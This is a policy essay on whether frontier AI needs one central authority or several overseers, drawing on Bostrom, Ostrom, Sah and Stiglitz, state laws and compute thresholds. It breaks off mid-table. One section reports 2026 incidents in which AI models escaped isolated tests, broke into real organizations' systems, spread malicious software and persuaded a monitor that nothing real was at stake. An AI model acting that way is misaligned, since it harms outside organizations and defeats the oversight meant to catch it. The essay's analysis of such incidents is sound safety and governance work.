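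Experts can also misjudge a danger they have studied closely. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly indicated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers it lucky that the error was in the second calculation and not the first. The story is a reason both to be cautious with new technology and to avoid trusting a gatekeeper's calculations too much.

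### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In the 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

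Three features define that condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

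Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, civilization could not endure the losses. The danger could also come from states, if a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first. It could come from millions of people who each do something slightly harmful for a small gain, as in a much worse version of global warming. An experiment that everyone believed safe could also prove catastrophic. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could tempt powerful actors as a first-strike weapon would. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

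Bostrom thinks that restricting particular technologies or changing people's motives would help only in some cases. A general solution would need policing that stops almost every attempt at mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and alert an officer to anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

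Bostrom argues that governments may not have time to wait for clear evidence before building a surveillance system, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Even clear evidence may not be enough. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance or world government. He concedes that world government would be a "single point of failure", because a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. A surveillance system kept on standby would also be ready for a tyrant to use. Bostrom suggests reducing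 that risk by requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. He would start with narrower measures, such as closer monitoring of dangerous biological research.

Secrecy could also help produce Scott's fourth condition, a weak civil society. In the story of the easy bomb, the US government cannot explain why it wants to ban nuclear physics, because the explanation would tell people how to make the bomb. An AI agency might have similar reasons for withholding evidence about a model's abilities. Judges and journalists cannot easily check a decision when its grounds are secret, so even without arresting anyone, an agency could weaken civil society's ability to correct it where it most needs correction.

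### Toner's answer and Manheim's reply

Toner calls Bostrom's paper probably her least favourite on existential risk. When she criticizes it, people commonly ask whether she thinks black balls are unreal, or that the world could deal with them without central control. Her answer has three parts:

1. If black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway.
2. People in AI safety fixate on solutions to black-ball problems and seem not to care how bad those solutions would be in a world without black balls.
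3. There may be some purely black balls, but there are probably also many dark grey ones, whose danger depends on how society is organized. Treating all of them as black would be a mistake.

Her opening point will not persuade anyone who thinks surveillance might work, since it assumes that the remedy fails. The other two are stronger. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger very seriously and still supports much of what she says about grey balls. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether people will discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. Whether a recipe is that dangerous depends partly on the circumstances. A pathogen that devastates one population may do little to another that has some immunity, and a missile is less of a threat if an effective shield was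 invented first. But Nielsen also allows for recipes that would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances, and he thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin under existing institutions.

Toner concedes that catastrophic misuse of AI, or AI that escapes human control, could end the open-ended society she wants, but says that preventing this by massively concentrating power would not count as success. Besides transparency, she favours whistleblower protection, outside auditors and technologies that defend against other technologies. She also wants developers to take some precautions before openly releasing frontier models.

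David Manheim, a researcher on large-scale risks, agrees with Toner that stasis and dynamism are an important dimension of the debate, but objects that dynamism depends on a predictable world. People learn to cooperate by dealing with one another repeatedly under rules that stay stable long enough for them to learn which choices benefit them. They can handle chance if they roughly know the odds, as with dice. When a technology keeps changing what each party can gain or lose, they may not even know what outcomes are possible. Postrel's enduring commitments and competing sets of local rules need time to develop, and very fast change may not leave enough.

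He compares this to evolution, in which random mutations can produce improvement, but the best rate of mutation falls as organisms become more complex. He also rejects Bostrom's urn metaphor because it suggests a single actor drawing one ball at a time. He instead pictures many actors moving through a landscape of possible technologies. Most steps change little, some open up very different futures, and a few lead to irreversible outcomes such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

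Manheim wants societies to keep building houses and power plants freely, but to build smarter-than-human AI only after a collective decision. This is an argument for slowing one technology, and it supports a central authority only if nothing else could slow that technology. Manheim does not conclude that governments should plan more. He draws on Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which predicted that technocratic planning would fail because it was too slow for an accelerating world. If Toffler was right, a central agency would struggle with fast change as much as the decentralized institutions Toner prefers would.

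### What each side must assume

A rough inequality shows where these writers differ. Central control is worth having if

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the probability that a civilization-destroying technology comes within reach, *r* is the share of that danger which control would remove, *L* is the loss, and *C* is the expected cost of control, including any tyranny it makes more likely. When *L* is enormous, the left side can seem to win however small *p* is. But a permanent world dictatorship is also an error that nobody can undo, so *C* may be enormous too. The size of the stakes does not settle the argument.

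Supporters of central control must assume that the authority could recognize the danger before it had ever occurred, and that the authority would be less likely to ruin the future than the developers it restrains. Scott and Hayek give reasons to doubt the authority's foresight, and Howard fears the damage that its concentrated power could do.

Toner's position assumes that most dangerous technologies give survivable warnings, and that governments and companies act on those warnings. The slow progress of nuclear disarmament is evidence against the second assumption. Manheim must assume that societies can slow AI down without creating the kind of authority Toner fears, but a rule binding every developer in the world would need some means of enforcement.

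The case for a powerful central authority is strongest where the harm would be permanent, one developer's wrong decision would affect everyone, and experts can identify the dangerous act in advance. Making a known type of pathogen deadlier meets these conditions fairly well, but much of what worries people about AI, such as its effects on jobs or schools, does not.

### The companies as planners

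Farrell thinks Silicon Valley also fits the description of the planner, whom critics of central oversight usually picture as a government official. In Programmable Mutter, he sees marked similarities between 1960s officials who planned cities for abstract citizens and entrepreneurs who believe algorithms will make the world more efficient and harmonious.

Farrell and Fourcade call the newer version "high-tech modernism", the use of machine learning to classify and organize social, economic and political life. Bureaucracies and algorithms both sort people into categories and act on them. The algorithms use far finer categories and adjust them automatically as people respond. Netflix, for instance, sorts viewers into more than two thousand groups, and a viewer's choices can change the groups themselves.

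This removes less information than an old-fashioned form, but it makes objecting harder. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, and anyone who looked at a map could see what they were doing. Credit scores replaced these categories with a calculation about each individual. Machine-learning systems may now use signals as obscure as the average battery level of a borrower's phone. People can hardly organize against a category when they don't know that they are in it or who else is. In the cases Scott describes, civil society was usually weak because of war or repression. On this account, a company can have a similar effect by making its decisions hard to see.

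The essay deals mainly with platforms such as Facebook and Amazon. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, finds the idea powerful but notes that it seems designed for advanced, more or less liberal economies. The case for applying the idea to frontier AI developers rests mostly on ownership. Farrell and colleagues warn that the owners of large models may be able to take the efficiency gains and leave other people worse off. They also deny that large models are intelligent agents. That view fits poorly with what models did in 2026, but the warning about ownership does not depend on it.

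Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the loudest warnings about superintelligent AI come from people building it, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. *Big Tech is Soviet* (2026) describes large technology firms as command-and-control systems internally, with much better information than any planner had in the 1950s.

Scott's conditions give a more mixed picture:

| Condition | Licensing agency in a democracy | Bostrom's worldwide surveillance | Leading AI company |
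|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative ordering | Of developers and models | Of everyone | Of users and their data |
| High-modernist ideology | Only if it pursues a chosen end state | A narrow aim, pursued by total means | Often, in its plans for work and science |
| Authoritarian power | Fines and closures, subject to courts | Enough to stop almost any act | No police or army of its own |
| Weak civil society | No, though secrecy could weaken it | Likely, since nobody could leave | Customers can leave while good rivals exist |

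A company often has the comprehensive ambitions that a licensing agency lacks, but it cannot force people to take part. Customers can switch to a rival, and rivals can try different methods. This protects people less if only two or three companies can build the best models, if those companies overlook the same problems, or if people must use their products to keep a job. It also does little for people who never chose to be customers but would be harmed by an accident.

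Weak oversight would therefore leave a few firms to make decisions that affect everyone, such as how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it. Strict oversight could do the same if only the largest firms could afford to comply. The firms are much more likely to become planners in Scott's sense if no one outside them can examine those decisions and force a change.

### Models that entered real systems in 2026

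If developers understood their own models well enough, outsiders would have less reason to examine them. Several incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 bear on whether they do. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests that should have had no internet connection.

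The three incidents caused limited harm. In one, a model obtained several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, 15 outside systems ran malicious software that a model had published. The earliest incident happened in April, and neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew the connection was open.

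The search of about 141,000 test runs was also incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, Anthropic found runs it had missed, including a fourth incident, which occurred in January. It then widened the search to some 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic announced these findings on September 9, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

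Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's statements. Its pre-release tests had not anticipated the incidents. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the case that most worried Anthropic, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

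So the developer's own knowledge was not enough, even with complete records and a strong interest in avoiding embarrassment. Outsiders helped, since a rival's disclosure prompted the first search and preparing for METR's review led to the discovery of the fourth incident. But an outsider without access to the records could have found very little. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

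Moving dangerous tests from companies to a state agency would not by itself make them safe. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

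Both sides of the argument about trial and error can cite these events. The mistakes were survivable, and the companies learned from them. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed, and in a simulated version of one incident its newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months, which would have been far too long if the harm had been spreading. A regulator that relied on developers' reports would have found out no sooner, because the developer did not know either.

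## Deciding between one authority and several

When a developer can miss a break-in by its own model for months, an obvious remedy is to have more than one body checking for such incidents. Political scientists have studied arrangements with several authorities since the 1960s, mostly in policing, irrigation and forestry. They found many cases in which small local bodies did better than a large central one, but they have much less evidence that overlapping authorities can prevent a catastrophe.

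### The case against "Gargantua"

In the 1950s, American reformers wanted to merge the many cities, towns and special districts within each metropolitan area. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) quoted some of the complaints about these areas, including "crazy-quilt pattern" and "organized chaos". The reformers' ideal was a single dominant centre for the whole region, and one name for this was "Gargantua".

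Vincent Ostrom, Elinor Ostrom's husband and collaborator, co-wrote that paper. He and his co-authors introduced the idea of a polycentric region, and thought that only studying the particular case could show whether its formally independent centres worked together as a system. The centres might do so by competing, by making contracts and joint arrangements, or by taking disputes to a central body such as a court. So a polycentric system can include a centre that settles disputes, as long as that centre doesn't make all the decisions.

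Elinor Ostrom's early research examined a groundwater basin on the California coast, where water companies, cities and oil companies were pumping so much that the sea was seeping in. They met every month in a private association, fought in court over who was to blame, and eventually asked the legislature and the voters to create a special district to replenish the basin. Nobody ran the whole basin, but the pumpers turned to public institutions when talking among themselves was not enough.

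### Small and large police departments

In 1970 Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues began testing the belief that merging small police departments would give people better service for less money. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes the results. In Indianapolis, the team compared three small towns bordering the city's police district with adjacent city neighbourhoods that had similar housing and incomes. Each town had 12,000 to 16,000 people and 18 to 25 officers, while the city's force had more than 1,100. The researchers surveyed residents because departments record crime in different ways, and may change their records once somebody uses them to judge performance.

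The large department did no better on any measure. Residents of the city neighbourhoods were victims of crime more often, got help less often, waited longer and saw less follow-up. The comparison of costs was unclear. Police services cost an estimated $10.72 a head in the city neighbourhoods and $12.76 in the towns, where the service was better.

Studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville found the same pattern of service, and the small departments in Grand Rapids also cost less. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per person on policing three poor Black neighbourhoods as two nearby poor Black villages spent on policing themselves, but the city residents were no more likely to report good experiences.

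A larger study, of 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis, found that the smallest departments were not always the best. Among neighbourhoods served by medium-sized departments of 11 to 76 officers, 79 percent scored above average on residents' ratings of how fast the police responded, compared with 33 percent of those served by departments of ten officers or fewer and 9 percent of those served by the two largest forces. But people served by the large forces were the least likely to know someone the police had mistreated.

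The team later studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that the best arrangement depended on the task. Areas with many separate patrol forces tended to be more efficient, and so did areas where only a few organizations ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. Patrolling depends on knowing the neighbourhood, while a laboratory is expensive and can serve a whole region.

These results are good evidence against merging everything. They are weaker evidence for overlapping authority, because the team found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. Residents had also partly chosen where to live, so some of the towns' good ratings may reflect who moved there.

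In *Community, Public Services and Responsiveness*, Ostrom (1974) recommended overlap in policing, with large and small departments in the same area, outside audits and an independent agency for complaints. She thought strict internal discipline in New York's police had, if anything, helped corruption continue by keeping outside investigators away. Her team's findings had supported community policing, but *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) describes it as generally ineffective once it became widespread, and attributes this to the way federal, state and local forces manoeuvred around one another.

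### Farmers' canals and government canals

The contrast was sharper in Nepal. In *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, Elinor Ostrom compared 183 irrigation systems run by farmers with 48 run by a government agency. Farmers at the far end of a canal get only the water that farmers upstream let through, so their supply is a good test of how well people cooperate. Enough water reliably reached the far end in 53 percent of the farmer-run systems and 11 percent of the agency-run systems.

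Most of the agency's systems had better engineering, with steel gates and cement-lined canals. Ostrom thinks the permanent dams and gates were part of the problem. Farmers have to repair a dam of mud and timber every year, and those who live near it need help from the farmers at the far end of the canal, who can then insist on a share of the water. A permanent dam removes that need, so the far-end farmers lose their bargaining power. Lining the canals did help them, because it reduced leaks.

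Ashok Regmi describes a case in which officials overlooked such relationships. In the Chiregad project, Nepal's irrigation department built a modern system over five systems that farmers already ran. It appointed a new committee that included none of the existing water managers. All five villages had enough water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

An official at the Ford Foundation, which funded the research, worried that the farmers' systems did better only because they were smaller. Ostrom's team added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones, and the farmers' systems still did better. But the sample may overstate the farmers' success, since systems that collapsed long ago are harder to find. Ostrom said that some farmer-run systems had failed completely.

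Most of these canals had a single governing body, regardless of who ran them, so the study is better evidence about who should govern than about how many governing bodies there should be. The more successful managers needed the canal themselves and depended on the people their rules affected.

### Which design principles held up

In 1990 Elinor Ostrom proposed eight principles that seemed to characterize lasting arrangements for managing shared resources such as forests and fisheries. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these principles against 91 studies. The studies' support averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The review also coded 77 cases as successes or failures and, where the evidence allowed, recorded which principles each followed.

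| Principle | Successes that followed it | Failures that followed it | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| Those affected can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
| Several nested layers of organization | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

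A case supports a principle if it succeeded while following it or failed without following it. Nested layers, the principle on the list closest to polycentric governance, had the weakest support and were the only one to miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). Many of the failures also had several layers.

The best-supported principle is that monitors should answer to the people who use the resource. In one Nepali forest, local users hired two guards, paid them with contributions from every household and supervised their work. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, and users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were starting to take too much wood from the second forest.

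The numbers are less reliable than they look, because each row covers a different set of cases. Few studies reported on every principle, and the review generally accepted the original researchers' judgments. Outcomes can also affect which principles a community adopts. A study of 95 Indian forests found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hired them in response to the damage. In an earlier working paper, Cox and Arnold were unsure whether the principles apply at other scales, as they would have to if extended from villages to AI companies.

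An experiment in Colombia suggests one way a central rule can backfire. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) had people in ten villages play a game about using a shared forest. In five villages, the players could talk between rounds. In the other five, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit on use, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection and a fine that the other players never learned about. People under the official limit took more from the forest than people who could talk. The weakly enforced rule seems to have displaced their sense of obligation while doing little to restrain them.

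### Where several centres do badly

Formally independent centres may have very unequal power. Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems*, complain that the leading accounts of polycentric governance pay "scant attention" to power. A small agency may have the legal right to disagree with a rich company but lack the staff to work out whether it should. Polycentric systems may also struggle to keep up with AI, which is changing faster than the environment. *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019) reports that many polycentric systems, studied over time, are struggling to cope with the speed and scope of environmental change.

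Having more agencies also creates more chances for each to assume that another is responsible. If their duties are vaguely divided, they could leave a gap like the one between Anthropic and its test contractor over internet access. If they all examine everything instead, each needs its own scarce experts, and developers must answer the same questions repeatedly, which is harder for a small company than a large one.

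Harms that cross borders are the hardest case. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Elinor Ostrom argued that policies adopted only at a global scale would not create enough trust among citizens and firms, and that free riding makes relying on a single governmental unit a weak solution. She wanted cities, companies and countries to start cutting emissions without waiting for a treaty, though she also considered a global regime necessary.

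Her argument suits climate change because the contributions add up. A tonne of carbon that one city saves counts even if the next city does nothing. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, described goods that work differently. On an island where each landowner builds a section of the sea wall, everyone's safety depends on the lowest section. Preventing the release of a catastrophic AI model works like the sea wall, since one careless country or company could undo everybody else's restraint. Finding a flaw in a model is nearly the opposite, because one evaluator who finds and publishes it can warn everyone.

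### How approvals combine

The number of reviewers matters less than what happens when they disagree. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled organizations whose members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one decision-maker can approve a project, even if another has rejected it.

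Suppose a reviewer approves a safe AI model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If the reviewers' errors are independent, different rules give very different results:

| Rule for approval | Safe model passes | Unsafe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Both of two must approve | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Either of two is enough | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 |
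| At least two of three must approve | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Any one of five is enough | 1 − 0.1⁵ ≈ 1.00 | 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 |

If each reviewer independently approves an unsafe model one time in five, adding a second reviewer cuts the risk to a fifth of what it was when both must approve, but nearly doubles it when either can approve alone. With five reviewers, a developer who can keep applying until someone agrees will get an unsafe model approved about two times in three. This can happen even if no reviewer is corrupt or careless, because the developer needs only one mistaken approval.

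Having several authorities allows forum shopping, in which a firm chooses the institution or jurisdiction whose rules suit it best. In March 2007, for example, the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and so moved to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis.

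Requiring both reviewers to agree has a cost too. Compared with a single reviewer, it blocks another 9 percent of safe models and stops another 16 percent of unsafe ones. If one submitted model in 20 is unsafe, the change pays off when

L / B > (0.95 × 0.09) / (0.05 × 0.16) ≈ 11

where *L* is the loss from releasing an unsafe model and *B* is the loss from blocking a safe one. For a model that might help someone to make a pathogen, *L* could easily be thousands of times *B*. For a model that might give poor homework advice, a second veto is probably a waste. A two-out-of-three vote reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer, but it lets through more unsafe models than a double veto does.

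All of this depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. Suppose that half the time both use the same test and therefore reach the same verdict. An unsafe model then gets past the double veto with probability

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

which is three times as high as before. If they always use the same test, the probability is 0.2, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Sharing a test does make forum shopping harder, because the fifth office tends to repeat the first one's refusal. But five offices that always use the same test are, for this purpose, one office with five addresses.

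A designer therefore has to know whether one body's refusal can stop a release, whether a developer can choose its reviewer, and how similar the reviewers' methods are. Regimes with the same number of agencies can differ widely on these points.

### State laws and federal preemption

The United States is arguing over whether to have one AI regulator or up to 50. In mid-2025, state legislatures had more than 1,000 AI bills before them (Hadfield 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). California passed a law on frontier models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed another, the RAISE Act, that December. Both require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and generally within 15 days in California. Neither law requires a permit to release a model.

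The combined effect of such laws depends on what they cover. If a state's rule applies to any model used there, a developer will usually follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, because building a separate product for each state is expensive. This resembles the double veto. If the rule applies only to companies based in the state, a developer can move to the state with the most lenient reviewer.

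Preemption means replacing state law with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, so opponents of the laws need a court ruling or valid federal rules that override them. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so from January 2027 a preemption statute would have to pass a Congress they control.

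Supporters of preemption are right that if 50 states demanded slightly different forms about the same model, they would multiply the paperwork without adding a useful check. California and New York both define frontier models by the same amount of training compute, 10^26 FLOP, so a dangerous model trained with less would fall outside both definitions. A second state enforcing the same threshold could help if the first is reluctant to act, but it wouldn't provide a new way to recognize danger.

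A milder form of preemption is a federal floor, which would set minimum duties and let states add to them, whereas a federal ceiling would stop states from doing more. Car pollution rules have long fallen between the two. Federal law sets national standards but has allowed California to seek waivers for stricter ones, which other states may copy, so manufacturers face two sets of rules instead of 50. However, the federal government can also withdraw this permission, as it did in June 2025 when Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling three of California's waivers.

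For now, the states are independent of the companies and largely independent of Washington. But both frontier laws rely heavily on developers to disclose their own tests and incidents, so a state will usually miss any problem that the developer misses.

### National AI security institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ technical staff who test frontier models, so they can find some things out for themselves. The two bodies answer to different governments, so no single company or country can abolish both. They belong to what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body above them.

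Their independence is also limited in other ways. The British institute has no legal power to block a release, and it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. A developer that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway or share less with the institute next time. The institute can still create difficulties for a developer by reporting what it finds, as it did with Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026.

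The two bodies have also worked closely together. In late 2024 they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Joint testing saves money and lets a small team learn from a larger one, but it also makes the two bodies' mistakes more alike. They could share computers, secure facilities and incident reports while each designs some tests that the other has not seen.

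### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to license private companies or non-profits as regulators. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It addresses the concerns that officials know too little to write detailed rules for AI and that industry should not decide for itself how much risk the public must accept.

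The scheme works in stages:

1. The government decides on the result it wants. For example, an AI model must not raise the risk of a terrorist making a biological weapon above the risk from existing non-AI tools.
2. It licenses several competing regulators, each of which invents its own tests and requirements for achieving that result.
3. Every AI developer covered by the law must sign up with one of them and follow its requirements.
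4. The government checks the regulators' performance and can suspend or cancel their licences.

Hadfield expects competition to draw money and talent into developing better tests. She compares the scheme with FINRA, the private body that regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA has a monopoly, whereas her plan would have several regulators, so the government could shut down a bad one without leaving the industry unregulated. She also proposes a confidential government register of frontier models, so that officials know which models exist.

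Developers choose their own regulator, which is the scheme's weak point. They like one that is cheap and quick, and some may like one that finds nothing wrong. Hadfield acknowledges that this gives regulators an incentive to be lenient, but she thinks the threat of losing all their business will keep them honest. In her view, the risk of capture is probably no higher than for a public agency, and perhaps lower. She says the whole scheme depends on the government's ability to regulate the regulators.

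That ability will vary with the danger. The government can count accidents involving self-driving cars and compare the regulators' records. It cannot do this for biological weapons, since it hopes there will be no attacks under any regulator, and a lax regulator could have the same record as a strict one for years. Officials would have to run their own tests, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to spare them from needing.

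*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and randomly checked their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. In the five-reviewer example, random assignment without a second try would reduce an unsafe model's chance of approval from 0.67 to 0.2. It would also weaken the competition for customers that Hadfield counts on, although regulators could still compete to keep their licences.

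Licensed regulators would be independent of developers only if the law made them so. Hadfield's proposal includes rules against conflicts of interest and would make it easy for developers to switch regulators. Easy switching prevents regulators from exploiting developers, but it also lets a developer leave a regulator that asks difficult questions. The law could reduce this problem by requiring the old regulator to send its unresolved concerns to the new one and to the government.

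### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators began working inside two leading AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic (October 2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that it had given six people from METR access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

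These arrangements address the problem that state disclosure laws cannot solve. People inside a company can read records that it has not thought to report. Preparing for METR's review had already led Anthropic to discover the January break-in.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the comparison fits their access better than their authority. Bank examiners work for a public agency with legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away or ignore an order to stop a dangerous practice. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. If METR concludes that a model is unsafe, it can say so publicly, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, Anthropic is still the only reviewer, though it now gets better advice.

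So the evaluators form their own judgments and largely decide what they publish, but their position is not independent. The Nepali forest guards who did well answered to the households that needed the forest, whereas the people who would suffer from a dangerous AI model did not choose METR and cannot replace it. A legislature could make the arrangement more like the forest guards' by giving evaluators a legal right of entry, public funding and a duty to report serious dangers to an agency that can act on them.

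Because METR is present at both Anthropic and OpenAI, its staff can recognize at one company a problem they have seen at the other, as far as confidentiality allows. But if METR's methods miss a danger at Anthropic, they may well miss it at OpenAI too. Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire offer some protection against this at OpenAI, provided they design their own tests and their agreed scopes overlap enough for more than one of them to examine the same danger.

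## Choosing what to measure: compute thresholds and chip controls

Whether one body oversees AI or several do, officials have to decide which models to scrutinize. Most laws on frontier AI use training compute as one criterion. Separate rules restrict who can buy the chips that supply that compute.

### Why regulators count compute

Measuring danger directly takes a finished model and skilled testers, who can still miss things. Compute is available much earlier. For an ordinary language model, a developer can estimate it as

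training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer therefore knows before training starts that the model will fall just short of 10^26.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) gives several other reasons for measuring compute. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, and an inspector can verify the amount used after training. Training a cutting-edge model also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

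The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over these three companies can affect much of the world's supply.

### The thresholds and who set them

The 2023 US order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any publicly known model had used in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

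The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its provider must then evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk because of its capabilities (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of its duties apply only if a model passes the law's threshold of 10^26 operations and the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Illinois now has a frontier law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with those of California and New York.

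### How a fixed number decays

Ball's main objection to compute thresholds, in Hyperdimensional, is that compute is a cost. He contrasts them with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks partly by size. Banks usually want to grow, so they tend to move towards closer supervision. AI developers would try to use less compute even if no law mentioned it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a similar worry that companies may stop just below 10^26 operations.

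Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year. After *t* years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 / 3^t

which is about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A month or so later it passes below the EU's threshold as well.

The threefold rate is close to a widely used estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months among models released between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

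| Halving time | 10^26 FLOP becomes, after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
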